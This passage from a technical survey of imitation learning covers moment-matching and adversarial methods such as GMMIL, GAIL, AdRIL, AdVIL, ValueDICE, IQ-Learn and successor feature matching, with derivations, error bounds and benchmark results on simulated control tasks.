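Kim and Pineau's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning* used the MMD to reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. Kim and Park's later method, generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), uses it as the training objective. In each round, the learner collects trajectories, computes the witness at every state-action pair it visited, and takes one policy-gradient step with the witness as the cost.

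The GMMIL experiments covered nine simulated control tasks, the largest of which was Humanoid, with 376 observed variables and 17 action variables. GMMIL and GAIL came close to the expert's performance, while cloning and two methods with linear rewards did badly, especially on the six robot tasks. With few demonstrations, GAIL got much worse on Reacher, Walker and Ant, but GMMIL did not, and its advantage reached 41%. GAIL was also sensitive to its discriminator's learning rate, a setting that GMMIL does not have.

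The linear-reward methods in the experiment used the raw state and action variables as features, so they could match only averages such as the mean joint angle. Their results show that raw variables are poor features, but leave open how a linear class with well-chosen features would perform.

*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) independently compared seven methods on four simulated robots, giving each the same tuning budget and five random seeds. GMMIL did best overall. It scored highest of the imitation methods on Hopper (1,193) and Walker2D (645), but cloning beat it on Ant (629 to 591) and HalfCheetah (509 to 226). On Walker2D, the demonstrations averaged 1,107, but reinforcement learning with the true reward reached only 536, so the policy optimiser probably limited every method that relied on it.

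GMMIL needs a lot of memory because it compares every learner point with every expert point. It used over 10 GB, about ten times as much as any other method in the comparison.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank also let the tuning procedure switch off the part of the witness that penalises similarity to the learner's own points, and it did so on half the robots. The remaining part rewards only similarity to the expert, and maximising it no longer minimises the MMD. In the kerb example, this reward is highest at 1.5 metres (0.78, against 0.68 at 1 metre), so the learner would always drive midway between the expert's two positions. That is harmless on a road, but a drone would hit a tree that stood between the two positions. With the penalty restored, a learner that always drives at 1.5 metres gets a reward of −0.22 there and −0.09 at 1 metre, which pushes it back towards the expert's positions.

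### Learning the kernel

A fixed kernel gives irrelevant differences in the raw variables the same weight as relevant ones. In *Variational Adversarial Kernel Learned Imitation Learning*, Yang, Vereshchaka and colleagues (2020) therefore train a network that transforms state-action pairs before the kernel compares them. They adjust the network to maximize the MMD between learner and expert, then update the policy against the resulting witness function. One version applies a Gaussian kernel to the transformed pairs, and the other also learns the frequencies from which the kernel is built.

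This enlarges the class of rewards from one kernel's unit ball to the unit balls of all the kernels the network can produce. However, simulated trajectories take a lot of computation to generate, so the method reuses them, and the network can learn to distinguish the particular samples instead of the two behaviours. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues add noise to the transformed pairs and penalise the amount of information they retain about the originals. They also limit how steeply the network's output can change with its input.

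The table gives their average scores, using the version that learns frequencies.

| Task | Expert | Learned kernel | Fixed kernel (GMMIL) | GAIL | Linear features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,502 | 2,340 | 2,099 | 2,215 | 1,145 |
| Ant | 2,434 | 2,349 | 2,127 | 1,780 | 752 |
| Walker2D | 972 | 735 | 706 | 477 | 138 |
| Humanoid | 232 | 199 | 95 | 79 | 79 |
| Humanoid Flagrun | 281 | 263 | 112 | 34 | 37 |

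Learning the kernel more than doubled the score on the two humanoid tasks, where states have many variables and the raw distance between two states is a poor measure of how similar they are. On Walker2D, the difference between the scores with the learned and fixed kernels is much smaller than their standard deviations (155 and 185).

Yang and colleagues also ran a traffic simulation with 101 state variables and 200 action variables. Their learned-kernel method earned 88% of the expert's reward, and GAIL earned 63%. But GAIL was closer to the expert on one moment, the number of vehicles at home after working hours. The expert had about 50, GAIL had 60 and the learned-kernel method had only 10. The method's high score therefore depends on how this reward weighs the different outcomes.

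Learning the kernel loses part of the advantage of a fixed one. The witness still has a closed form for any given kernel, but finding the kernel is again a game between two networks.

### AdRIL and SQIL

GMMIL recomputes its cost from the latest policy's trajectories alone. AdRIL, the reward-matching algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, also uses a kernel but includes trajectories from all earlier policies. To derive it, let L_i(f) be the learner's expected total of f in round i minus the expert's, which equals T times the payoff U1.

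The value f(x) is the inner product of f with k(x, ·), the function that gives every point's similarity to x. The gradient of f(x) with respect to the whole function f is therefore k(x, ·), and the gradient of L_i is

E_{π_i}[ Σ_t k((s_t, a_t), ·) ] − E_{π_E}[ Σ_t k((s_t, a_t), ·) ]

This gradient equals the witness up to a scale factor. AdRIL averages these gradients over all rounds so far and uses the average as the cost function. The learner then minimizes this cost with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards randomness, and adds its new trajectories to the pool.

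The reward is easiest to interpret with a kernel that is 1 for identical pairs and 0 otherwise. Suppose each round collects as much data as the demonstrations contain, and no pair appears twice within the same data set. After k rounds, a pair's reward is 1 if it was demonstrated and 0 otherwise, minus 1/k for each past visit by the learner. A demonstrated pair that the learner visited in every round therefore has reward 0. A pair that was not demonstrated and that the learner visited in only one round has reward −1/k, and this penalty shrinks as the learner avoids the pair in later rounds.

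*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) assigns a fixed reward of 1 to demonstrated steps and 0 to the learner's own, and draws half of each training batch from each group. When the learner strays, these rewards lead it back towards demonstrated states, because that is where it can get reward. SQIL beat behavioural cloning and was competitive with GAIL on tasks that included image-based games.

However, as the learner improves, it fills its own data with expert-like steps labelled 0. If a step is equally common in both halves of the batch, its labels average 1/2. The incentive to act like the expert shrinks from 1 to 1/2 as the learner succeeds, and without the equal split it would keep shrinking towards zero. Reddy and colleagues found that this did no harm if they stopped training once the loss reached its minimum. AdRIL's rewards also shrink as the match improves, but those changes are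 steps in solving the moment-matching game, so AdRIL, unlike SQIL, has a bound on the final payoff.

In experiments with 500,000 steps of practice and 5 runs per method, AdRIL learned from 5 demonstrations on HalfCheetah and 20 on Ant. It beat GAIL on both and avoided the sudden collapse that SQIL suffered. On HalfCheetah, it needed far fewer demonstrations than behavioral cloning to learn a strong policy.

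Some of this advantage may come from tuning. AdRIL is sensitive to how often it updates the discriminator. Swamy and colleagues tried six intervals from 1,250 to 50,000 and kept the one with the most stable updates, but they ran GAIL close to its default settings. The best interval was the shortest they tried, so a shorter one might work better. They also drew half of each batch from the demonstrations on Ant but not on HalfCheetah. They warn that this equal split can badly hurt the learner on some tasks.

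### Bounded and Lipschitz rewards

A designer who does not trust any list of features or kernel can use a much larger class of functions. The class of all functions between −1 and 1 gives total variation, scaled to twice its usual value. The Wasserstein distance comes from the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions, which change by at most 1 per unit of distance. It is also the smallest average distance the learner's points would have to move to match the expert's.

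The expert below drives at 1 and 2 metres from the kerb, as before.

| Candidate rewards | Learner at 0 and 3 m | Learner at 0.9 and 2.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in distance, weight at most 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 1-Lipschitz (Wasserstein) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Between −1 and 1 (total variation) | 2 | 2 |

Total variation ignores how close the learner's states are to the expert's, but it limits the loss under every bounded reward, including one that is low at 0.9 metres and high at 1 metre. The Wasserstein distance falls steadily as the learner improves, but it only limits the loss under rewards that change gradually. If the reward drops by 1 over the last centimetre before the kerb, it changes at a rate of 100 per metre. A Wasserstein distance of 0.1 metres then only guarantees a loss of at most 10 per step, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 2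 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The Wasserstein distance can also be slow to compute in large problems. *Imitation Learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (2020) uses a smoothed version that is faster.

Distances over large function classes are also harder to estimate from data. Two samples of the same expert's driving, measured to the micrometre, would probably share no values, so their total variation distance would be 2 even though the driver is the same. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) raises this problem for exact matching. In a large environment, most of the expert's possible state-action pairs are missing from the demonstrations, and a learner that matched the demonstrations exactly would never visit them. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD between two independent samples of N points from the same distribution averages at most 2/N, regardless of the number of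 variables.

Another option is to keep a large class of reward functions but penalise large rewards. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, combine such a penalty with one on the policy. They prove that the imitation gap, measured with the penalties included, shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N for K practice episodes and N demonstrations. The later section on few demonstrations covers such rates.

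### When the true reward is outside the class

Suppose the true reward is −1 for each step touching the kerb and 0 otherwise, and the only feature is distance from the kerb. The learner at 0 and 3 metres matches the expert's average distance exactly, but it touches the kerb on half of its steps and so loses 50 over a 100-step episode. Better optimisation or more demonstrations cannot help, because the matching error is already zero.

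With a Gaussian kernel, an MMD of exactly zero means that the two distributions are identical, so the learner matches the expert on every reward. At any positive MMD, the guarantee depends on how well the kernel's functions can approximate the reward. Let g be a function in the kernel's space with norm B, and suppose it differs from the true reward by at most e at every state-action pair. Then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ T · B · MMD + 2eT

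The first term bounds the gap under g, and the second allows for approximation error in the same way as with Abbeel and Ng's features. A smooth g has a small norm but may approximate the true reward poorly, and a closer approximation may have a very large norm.

For σ = 1, consider a kerb penalty of the form −exp(−z²/s), where z is the distance from the kerb. Its norm is 1 at s = 1 and 1.9 at s = 0.51, and for s ≤ 0.5 the penalty is not in the kernel's function space. This kernel therefore cannot exactly represent a penalty of this shape that falls to half its height within 59 centimetres. If the designer knows that only the last few centimetres matter, adding a contact indicator as a feature is better than relying on a general-purpose kernel to represent such a sharp penalty.

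### Equal averages, unequal risks

All the classes so far contain functions of a single state and action. Matching them controls the expected total reward, but not how much the total varies from one episode to the next.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, give a three-step example. At the second step, the agent receives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. At the last step, it chooses a further reward of 1 or 0. The expert chooses 1 only if it received 0 earlier, so its return (total reward) is always 1. A learner whose policy depends only on the current state, and which chooses each final reward half the time, has the same occupancy measure as the expert and so matches every reward moment. Yet its return is 0 in a quarter of episodes and 2 in another quarter.

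Fixing this requires a policy that depends on the reward collected so far. If a policy doesn't depend on the past and chooses the final 0 with probability α, its returns are 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities α/2, 1/2 and (1 − α)/2, and the Wasserstein distance to the expert's return is 1/2 for every α.

Lazzati and Metelli therefore match the whole distribution of returns in Wasserstein distance. For rewards between 0 and 1 and horizon T, if that distance is at most ε, the expected returns differ by at most ε and the variances of the returns by at most 4Tε. The average return in the worst 5% of episodes differs by at most 20ε. They chose the Wasserstein distance because total variation can require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the horizon.

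Their simplest algorithm, RS-BC, is behavioural cloning with the reward collected so far, rounded to a grid, added to the state. Another, RS-KT, also uses the environment's known dynamics. On 50 small random problems with experts whose actions depended on their history, ordinary cloning still had a distance of 0.068 after 10,000 demonstrations, compared with 0.005 for RS-BC and 0.011 for RS-KT. With a coarser grid, RS-KT did worse than ordinary cloning. When the expert did not use its history, ordinary cloning was the best of the three.

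These algorithms need to know the expert's reward, which is usually unknown in imitation learning. For unknown rewards, Lazzati and Metelli prove that the number of demonstrations need not grow exponentially if the dynamics are known, but they give no practical algorithm. They also tested only small problems with finitely many states.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer an unknown reward that may be random. They argue that a distance between the expert's and learner's returns is not enough for this, because it measures how much the two differ but not which is better. Their method looks for a reward under which the expert is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Anyone who prefers more reward to less would then rate the expert at least as highly as the learner, whatever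 their attitude to risk.

In the three-step example, the original reward fails this test. The expert's return always exceeds 0.5, while the learner's does so only three-quarters of the time, but only the learner's return ever exceeds 1.5. A risk-averse judge would therefore prefer the expert and a risk-seeking judge would prefer the learner, although their expected returns are equal.

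## Learning the features: from apprenticeship learning to adversarial imitation

A designer who fixes a list of features or a kernel in advance may leave out something the expert cares about. Instead, a discriminator network can be trained to find whatever distinguishes the learner from the expert. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, derived this approach by analyzing how inverse reinforcement learning affects the learner's occupancy measure. The derivation also covers the older apprenticeship methods.

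### Inverse reinforcement learning as occupancy matching

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost function under which the expert does better than other policies. Many cost functions fit a given set of demonstrations, so Ho and Ermon add a convex penalty ψ(c) that is small for plausible costs c and large for implausible ones. They also give the learner credit for randomness, measured by the entropy Ent(π) = E_π[ −Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t) ]. The inverse step picks the cost c that maximises

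min over π of ( E_π[ Σ_t c(s_t, a_t) ] − Ent(π) ) − E_{π_E}[ Σ_t c(s_t, a_t) ] − ψ(c)

A reinforcement learning step then finds the policy with the lowest expected cost minus entropy under that c.

To see which policy this produces, let ρ_E be the expert's occupancy measure and define

L(ρ, c) = Σ ( ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a) ) c(s, a) − Ent(ρ) − ψ(c)

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so choosing ρ amounts to choosing π. (Ho and Ermon use discounted costs. Including the step number in the state gives the finite-horizon version.)

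The inverse step finds the cost c that maximises the minimum of L over ρ. L is convex in ρ and concave in c, and the achievable occupancy measures form a compact convex set, so the order of minimisation and maximisation does not affect the value. L therefore has a saddle point. The inverse step finds the cost at this saddle point, and the reinforcement learning step finds the occupancy measure, which is unique because the entropy is strictly concave.

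Taking the steps in the opposite order leads to the same occupancy measure. For a fixed ρ, the largest value over c of the terms that involve c is

ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) = sup over c of ( Σ ( ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a) ) c(s, a) − ψ(c) )

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − Ent(π)

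The cost function has dropped out, leaving a measure of how far the learner's occupancy is from the expert's. The penalty on costs determines which measure it is.

In the toy car example, the learner's occupancy minus the expert's is −0.29 for holding the lane, 0.19 for drifting and 0.10 for staying on the verge. Suppose ψ(c) is half the sum of the squared costs. The best c then equals these differences, so it assigns a cost of 0.19 to drifting and −0.29 to holding the lane. The conjugate is half the sum of the squared differences, or about 0.065.

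If ψ is zero for every cost, its conjugate is zero when the two occupancies agree and infinite otherwise. The learner must then match the expert's occupancy exactly, which is a bad idea with few demonstrations, as the previous section explained.

### Hard limits and soft penalties

Apprenticeship learning restricts the costs to a class C, such as all linear functions of some features with bounded weights. In Ho and Ermon's framework, this corresponds to a penalty that is zero inside C and infinite outside. The conjugate is then

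ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = sup over c in C of ( E_π[ Σ_t c(s_t, a_t) ] − E_{π_E}[ Σ_t c(s_t, a_t) ] )

If C contains −c whenever it contains c, this is T times the integral probability metric between the normalised occupancies. For the car, when C is the set of all costs between −1 and 1, it equals 0.58, as before.

With the entropy term, the learner accepts a worse match in exchange for a more random policy. Multiplying every cost in C by a factor α multiplies the matching term by α and leaves the entropy term unchanged, so the result approaches apprenticeship learning without entropy as α grows.

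GAIL replaces the hard limit with a penalty that depends on the expert's data. It allows any cost that is negative everywhere and sets

ψ(c) = E_{π_E}[ Σ_t g(c(s_t, a_t)) ], with g(x) = −x − log(1 − e^x)

The function g is smallest at x = −log 2, about −0.69, and grows without bound as x approaches zero. A cost function that assigns the expert's actions nearly the highest possible cost therefore incurs a very large penalty.

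Writing c = log D, where D lies between 0 and 1, simplifies the conjugate. The two terms in which the expert's occupancy multiplies c cancel, leaving

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = sup over D of ( E_π[ Σ_t log D(s_t, a_t) ] + E_{π_E}[ Σ_t log(1 − D(s_t, a_t)) ] )

This is the objective of a classifier that estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the learner. Let P and Q be the normalised occupancies of learner and expert. The best classifier is D = P/(P + Q), and substituting it gives

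ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = 2T · ( JS(P, Q) − log 2 )

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M is the even mixture of P and Q. (Ho and Ermon add the two terms instead of averaging them.) Up to a constant and a scale factor, GAIL therefore minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, minus an entropy term.

In the car example, the best classifier gives D = 0.46 for holding the lane and values approaching 1 for drifting and staying on the verge. The learner's cost is log D, which is −0.77 for holding the lane and almost 0 for the other two, so the learner should hold the lane more often.

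### Why GAIL is not an IPM, and why it still bounds the gap

An IPM compares the average of the same function under two distributions, whereas GAIL averages log D for the learner and log(1 − D) for the expert. As a result, the two measures shrink at different rates as the learner improves. Suppose the expert in a one-step task takes each of two actions half the time, and the learner takes the first action 90% of the time. If the learner improves to 54%, its gap from the expert falls from 40 percentage points to 4, and every IPM also falls by a factor of ten because expectations are linear. The Jensen–Shannon divergence falls from 0.102 to 0.0008, a factor of about 127.

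GAIL's divergence nevertheless limits the imitation gap, as Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, proved. Let TV be the total variation distance, half the sum of |P − Q| over all state-action pairs. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

J(π_E) − J(π) = T Σ ( Q(s, a) − P(s, a) ) r(s, a) ≤ 2T · TV(P, Q)

Pinsker's inequality states that KL is at least twice the squared total variation distance. The mixture M lies halfway between P and Q, so its distance from each is TV(P, Q)/2. Applying Pinsker's inequality to both halves of the divergence gives

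JS(P, Q) ≥ TV(P, M)² + TV(Q, M)² = ½ TV(P, Q)²

and therefore

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2T √( 2 JS(P, Q) )

For the car, JS is 0.053, which gives a bound of 1.30. Total variation gives a bound of 0.58, and the true gap is 0.29. The square root makes the JS bound especially loose when the learner visits states the expert never visits. If the learner spends 1% of its steps in such states and otherwise matches the expert, JS is about 0.0035, and the JS bound on the loss is about eight times the total variation bound.

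Xu and colleagues contrast this linear growth in T with the quadratic growth in their bound for cloning. The earlier caveat about comparing rates applies here too, since a small divergence between whole occupancies can be harder to achieve. In their experiments with scarce data, using three demonstrations on three simulated robots, cloning fell behind GAIL as they lengthened the effective horizon by discounting future rewards less, though they ran each method only three times.

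### Training the discriminator

GAIL approximates D with a neural network. In each round, the learner collects trajectories, the discriminator takes one gradient step to better distinguish them from the demonstrations, and the policy takes one step to reduce total log D. The policy step uses trust region policy optimization, which limits how much the policy can change in one update. Unlike older inverse reinforcement learning methods, GAIL does not train a policy to completion for each candidate cost.

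Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks. The table shows four of them with the smallest number of demonstrations used for each.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | GAIL | Linear features | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | 4,516 | 734 | −494 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 3,614 | 3,572 | 51 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 3,187 | −2,053 | 1,612 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 10,201 | 5,093 | 1,397 |

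Linear features were enough on Hopper, but on Ant they led to a policy far worse than random actions, which score −70. Cloning did poorly partly because the data sets were small. Four demonstrations, with about 50 state-action pairs each, provided only about 200 labelled examples. With 25 demonstrations, cloning reached 3,719 on HalfCheetah. On Reacher, a simple arm-control task, cloning beat GAIL with four demonstrations, scoring −11 to GAIL's −67.

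GAIL reduces the need for demonstrations but requires a lot of interaction with the environment. It used 25 million state-action pairs on HalfCheetah and 75 million on Humanoid, comparable to what the experts needed to learn from the true reward.

Training can also be unstable. A discriminator that is too weak fails to detect real differences, while one that is too strong can memorise the samples, because two finite samples of continuous states almost never share a point. D is then close to 1 at every point the learner visited and close to 0 at every demonstrated point, however similar the two behaviours are. The cost log D is nearly the same wherever the learner has been, so it gives the learner little indication of how to improve. A kernel with too narrow a bandwidth fails in the same way, but the bandwidth is a single number that the designer can inspect and change.

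A common remedy is a gradient penalty, which adds to the discriminator's loss when its output changes too steeply with its input. The penalty favours functions that change gradually, similar to the class used to define the Wasserstein distance. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GAIL did better with a moderate penalty weight, such as 0.1 or 1, than with no penalty or a weight of 10. Choosing the weight is in effect choosing a function class, so a designer who trains a discriminator still has to decide which differences are plausible.

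### AdVIL: moving the game onto recorded data

GAIL must run the learner's policy to compare it with the expert. AdVIL, the algorithm of Swamy and colleagues for off-policy Q moments, removes this requirement with a change of variables. It starts from the IPM for reward moments:

sup over f of ( E_π[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] − E_{π_E}[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] )

Now write f = v − B^π v, where v is another function of states and actions and

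(B^π v)(s_t, a_t) = E[ v(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) ]

Here the environment produces s_{t+1}, the learner's policy picks a_{t+1}, and v is zero after the last step. If f is a cost, v is the total cost from the current step to the end of the episode when the learner chooses all later actions.

Along the learner's own trajectories, each v(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the first term, E_π[ v(s_1, a_1) ]. The expert's trajectories do not cancel in the same way, because B^π uses the learner's next action and not the expert's. The objective becomes

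E_π[ v(s_1, a_1) ] − E_{π_E}[ Σ_t ( v(s_t, a_t) − E_{a∼π(s_{t+1})}[ v(s_{t+1}, a) ] ) ]

Learner and expert start from the same distribution of states, so the first term is also an average over the expert's first states, with the learner choosing the action. It supplies the one missing term in the sum, which gives

sup over v of E_{π_E}[ Σ_t ( E_{a∼π(s_t)}[ v(s_t, a) ] − v(s_t, a_t) ) ]

This is T times the off-policy payoff U2, and it also follows directly from the performance difference lemma. Every state in it comes from the demonstrations, so AdVIL can train without an environment.

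The change of variables is exact, but the guarantee worsens from 2εT to 2εT² because of the class of functions v ranges over. Keeping the linear bound would require restricting v to functions for which v − B^π v is a plausible cost. Checking this requires knowing where the learner's actions lead, which the demonstrations do not show. AdVIL therefore lets v range over a fixed class of networks, and because v represents a total cost, it can be T times as large as the cost of one step.

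In training, v takes gradient steps to increase the payoff, and the policy takes steps to decrease it. The learning rate for v is 100 times the policy's, so v stays close to the worst case for the current policy. Swamy and colleagues found that stable training required small learning rates, large batches and regularisation of both networks.

### ValueDICE and the expectation of an exponential

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, had already used a similar change of variables in ValueDICE. Like AdVIL, it learns a policy from recorded data without a separate reinforcement learning step. But ValueDICE minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the variational form

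KL(P‖Q) = sup over f of ( E_P[f] − log E_Q[e^f] )

Substituting f = v − B^π v, with the learner as P and the expert as Q, reduces the first term to an average over starting states. The second term needs only the expert's data but contains the expectation of an exponential.

Such an expectation is hard to estimate from small batches. Suppose f is 10 on one in every 1,000 expert pairs and 0 on the rest. The true value of log E[e^f] is about 3.1. A batch of 256 pairs contains none of the rare ones 77% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. If it contains exactly one, the estimate is about 4.5. AdVIL would need only the average of f, which is 0.01, so a batch that misses the rare pairs would be off by only 0.01.

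In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (2021), Sun, Mahajan and colleagues point out that gradients computed from such batches are always biased. They also object that ValueDICE adds the learner's own past data to the objective when demonstrations are scarce, which changes the problem it solves. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with demonstrations from four sources and found that it was sensitive to the source and could fail to learn the expert's policy. Both papers promote competing methods, but the bias from the exponential follows from the objective itself.

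Swamy and colleagues compared AdVIL with ValueDICE and behavioral cloning on HalfCheetah and Ant, using 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 demonstrations and five runs per setting. AdVIL matched the other two in most settings. It needed 50,000 steps on HalfCheetah and 100,000 on Ant, whereas ValueDICE trained for 500,000 on both. The public ValueDICE code, which other researchers had been running, used data from the learner's own runs even with that option switched off, so Swamy and colleagues modified it to train only on demonstrations.

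Training AdVIL for longer could make its performance collapse. The warning sign was a sudden, large fluctuation in the policy's loss after a long, steady decline. Someone training AdVIL can watch for this without running the policy, which matters because the method is meant for settings where the learner can't interact with the environment.

The clearest result of these tests is that AdVIL reached the same quality as ValueDICE with much less computation. The tests do not show that choosing a worst-case value function produces better policies than cloning, because cloning with 25 demonstrations nearly matched the expert on both robots and left almost no room for improvement. AdVIL's policy loss also included a squared-error term, so ordinary cloning may account for part of its performance.

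### IQ-Learn: one function for both players

*IQ-Learn* (2021) removes the separate policy player. It uses soft action values, which count the policy's future entropy as part of the reward. For a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one soft action-value function, so the search can run over Q instead of over rewards. The best policy for a given Q also has a closed form:

π_Q(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V_Q(s) ), with V_Q(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

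A single network for Q therefore determines both the policy and the implied reward, r_Q(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − E[ V_Q(s_{t+1}) ]. The substitution is like AdVIL's, but it includes entropy and uses rewards instead of costs.

The role of the penalty ψ becomes clear if it is set to zero. Inverse reinforcement learning then maximises the expert's total under r_Q minus the best achievable total with entropy, which is the average of V_Q(s_1). The sum telescopes again:

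E_{π_E}[ Σ_t r_Q(s_t, a_t) ] − E[ V_Q(s_1) ] = E_{π_E}[ Σ_t ( Q(s_t, a_t) − V_Q(s_t) ) ] = E_{π_E}[ Σ_t log π_Q(a_t | s_t) ]

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so without a penalty the method is behavioural cloning. Any advantage over cloning must come from the penalty on r_Q, which depends on the next state and so adds information about the dynamics. Learning a single Q avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, but the designer still has to choose a penalty that rules out implausible rewards.

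### Successor feature matching

AdVIL and IQ-Learn need the expert's actions. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs only the expert's states and an environment to practise in. Like Abbeel and Ng's method, it matches feature totals, but it learns the features, and it does not train an adversary.

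Let φ(s) be a vector of features of state s. The successor features μ^π(s, a) are the expected discounted total of φ from state s onward if the agent takes action a and then follows π. A network can learn them the way reinforcement learning algorithms learn action values, by moving its prediction for the current step towards φ(s) plus the discounted prediction for the next step. For any reward w · φ(s), the action value is w · μ^π(s, a).

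Let μ_E and μ_π be the expert's and the learner's expected feature totals from the start of an episode. As in the previous section, if the weights w have Euclidean length at most B, the witness points along the difference between these totals:

w* = B ( μ_E − μ_π ) / ‖ μ_E − μ_π ‖₂

This closed form replaces the trained discriminator. The method also does not need a separate value network for each new reward, because μ^π gives the action values for every w.

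Each training round consists of the following steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment and stores what happens.
2. The algorithm averages φ over the demonstrations to update μ_E, and estimates μ_π from the stored data.
3. The policy shifts towards actions with a high value of w* · μ^π(s, a).
4. The feature network trains on its own prediction task.

The estimate of μ_π uses the same telescoping as AdVIL. It takes the successor features at each state, subtracts their discounted value at the next state, and averages the differences over a suitably weighted set of past transitions. This average gives the learner's feature total from the start. The learner can therefore reuse data from its earlier policies.

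In the main version, the feature network learns to predict the next state from φ(s) and the learner's action. Jain and colleagues compared this with five alternatives. Features from a fixed random network scored 244 on Walker Walk, against 917 for next-state prediction. Features that help infer which action the learner took did well on the walker tasks but scored only 151 on Quadruped Jump, where next-state prediction scored 799. Adversarially trained features did better than next-state prediction on some tasks, including Quadruped Run (737 against 672), but worse on others, such as Cheetah Run (374 against 649).

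The main experiments used ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, with one demonstration, a million steps of practice and ten runs per task. The table gives the average return over the ten tasks. The default policy optimiser was TD7, but some methods also ran with TD3, which is weaker.

| Method | Expert actions needed | Discriminator | Average return (TD7) | Average return (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
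| Successor feature matching | No | No | 810 | 793 |
| GAIfO | No | Yes | 676 | 562 |
| State-only "moment matching" | No | Yes | 624 | 420 |
| OPOLO | No | Yes | 613 | – |
| Cloning | Yes | No | 139 | – |
| IQ-Learn | Yes | No | 122 | – |

OPOLO, behavioral cloning and IQ-Learn did not use TD7 but are in that column because they are part of the same main comparison. GAIfO is a version of GAIL that compares pairs of successive states, and OPOLO adds a model that predicts the expert's actions.

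Successor feature matching had the highest average return on six of the ten tasks, including most of the quadruped tasks. OPOLO had the highest return on Walker Flip and Walker Run, and the moment-matching baseline did on Cheetah Run and Quadruped Walk. For practitioners, the most useful result is perhaps that successor feature matching's performance dropped only slightly with TD3, while that of the two adversarial methods tested with both optimisers dropped much more. Those two methods also needed a gradient penalty, a falling learning rate and a special optimiser to stabilise training.

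Jain and colleagues used a Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of an IPM in their "moment matching" baseline, which made it closer to GAIL, so we can learn less about IPMs from the comparison than the baseline's name suggests. They also wrote their own implementations of this baseline and of GAIfO.

All episodes in these tasks last 1,000 steps, which avoids a known bias in learned rewards. GAIL's cost log D, for example, is negative at every step, so each extra step lowers the total cost. If an episode ends when the robot falls, this cost favors staying upright even before the discriminator has learned anything about the expert. Results from fixed-length tasks do not show how the methods would handle this bias.

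The guarantee for successor feature matching requires the expert's reward to be a linear function of the learned features. Jain and colleagues expect features that distinguish many behaviours to be rich enough, and take their high returns as support, but they did not test the assumption directly. Since the true rewards on these benchmarks are known, one could fit a linear function of the learned features to them and measure the error on new states. Features that predict the next state well could still fail this test, because the predictor's second network can extract information from φ in nonlinear ways. For example, φ could encode a car's exact position even if no linear function of φ indicates whether the car is touching the kerb.

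### What a small gap certifies

When training ends, the discriminator may find almost no difference between learner and expert because its network can't represent the functions that distinguish them. Xu and colleagues therefore analyse the IPM over the class 𝒟 of functions the network can represent. If 𝒟 contains only constants, for example, the IPM is zero for every pair of policies.

To rule out such cases, Xu and colleagues assume that the reward is a combination of functions in 𝒟, r = c_0 + Σ_i c_i D_i. Both policies collect the same total from the constant c_0 when episodes have equal length, so it cancels. If 𝒟 contains −D whenever it contains D, each remaining term contributes at most |c_i| times the distance per step. Hence

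J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ T · ‖r‖_𝒟 · d_𝒟(P, Q)

where d_𝒟 is the IPM over 𝒟 and ‖r‖_𝒟 is the smallest possible sum of |c_i|.

A gradient penalty can therefore weaken the guarantee. If the penalty limits discriminators to a slope of 1 per metre, the earlier kerb reward, which changes by 100 per metre, has a ‖r‖_𝒟 of at least 100. For the same distance, the guarantee is then at least 100 times weaker than if 𝒟 contained the reward itself. Allowing steeper functions would avoid this but make the distance harder to estimate.

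A small gap can also mean that the discriminator trained badly. A large gap on fresh trajectories is more conclusive because, apart from sampling error, the gap for a single discriminator cannot exceed the largest gap in the class.

A stricter check is to freeze the policy, train several new discriminators from scratch on some of the trajectories, and evaluate them on the rest. If any discriminator measures a large gap, the earlier small gap was misleading. If none does, the evidence is stronger, but it still covers only the functions those networks could learn.

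Successor feature matching has a closed-form witness for any given features, so poor discriminator training cannot cause it to miss a difference. The network that predicts feature totals can still be wrong, but averaging φ over new trajectories from the final policy gives an estimate that does not depend on that network.

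## Solving the game and the cost of exploration

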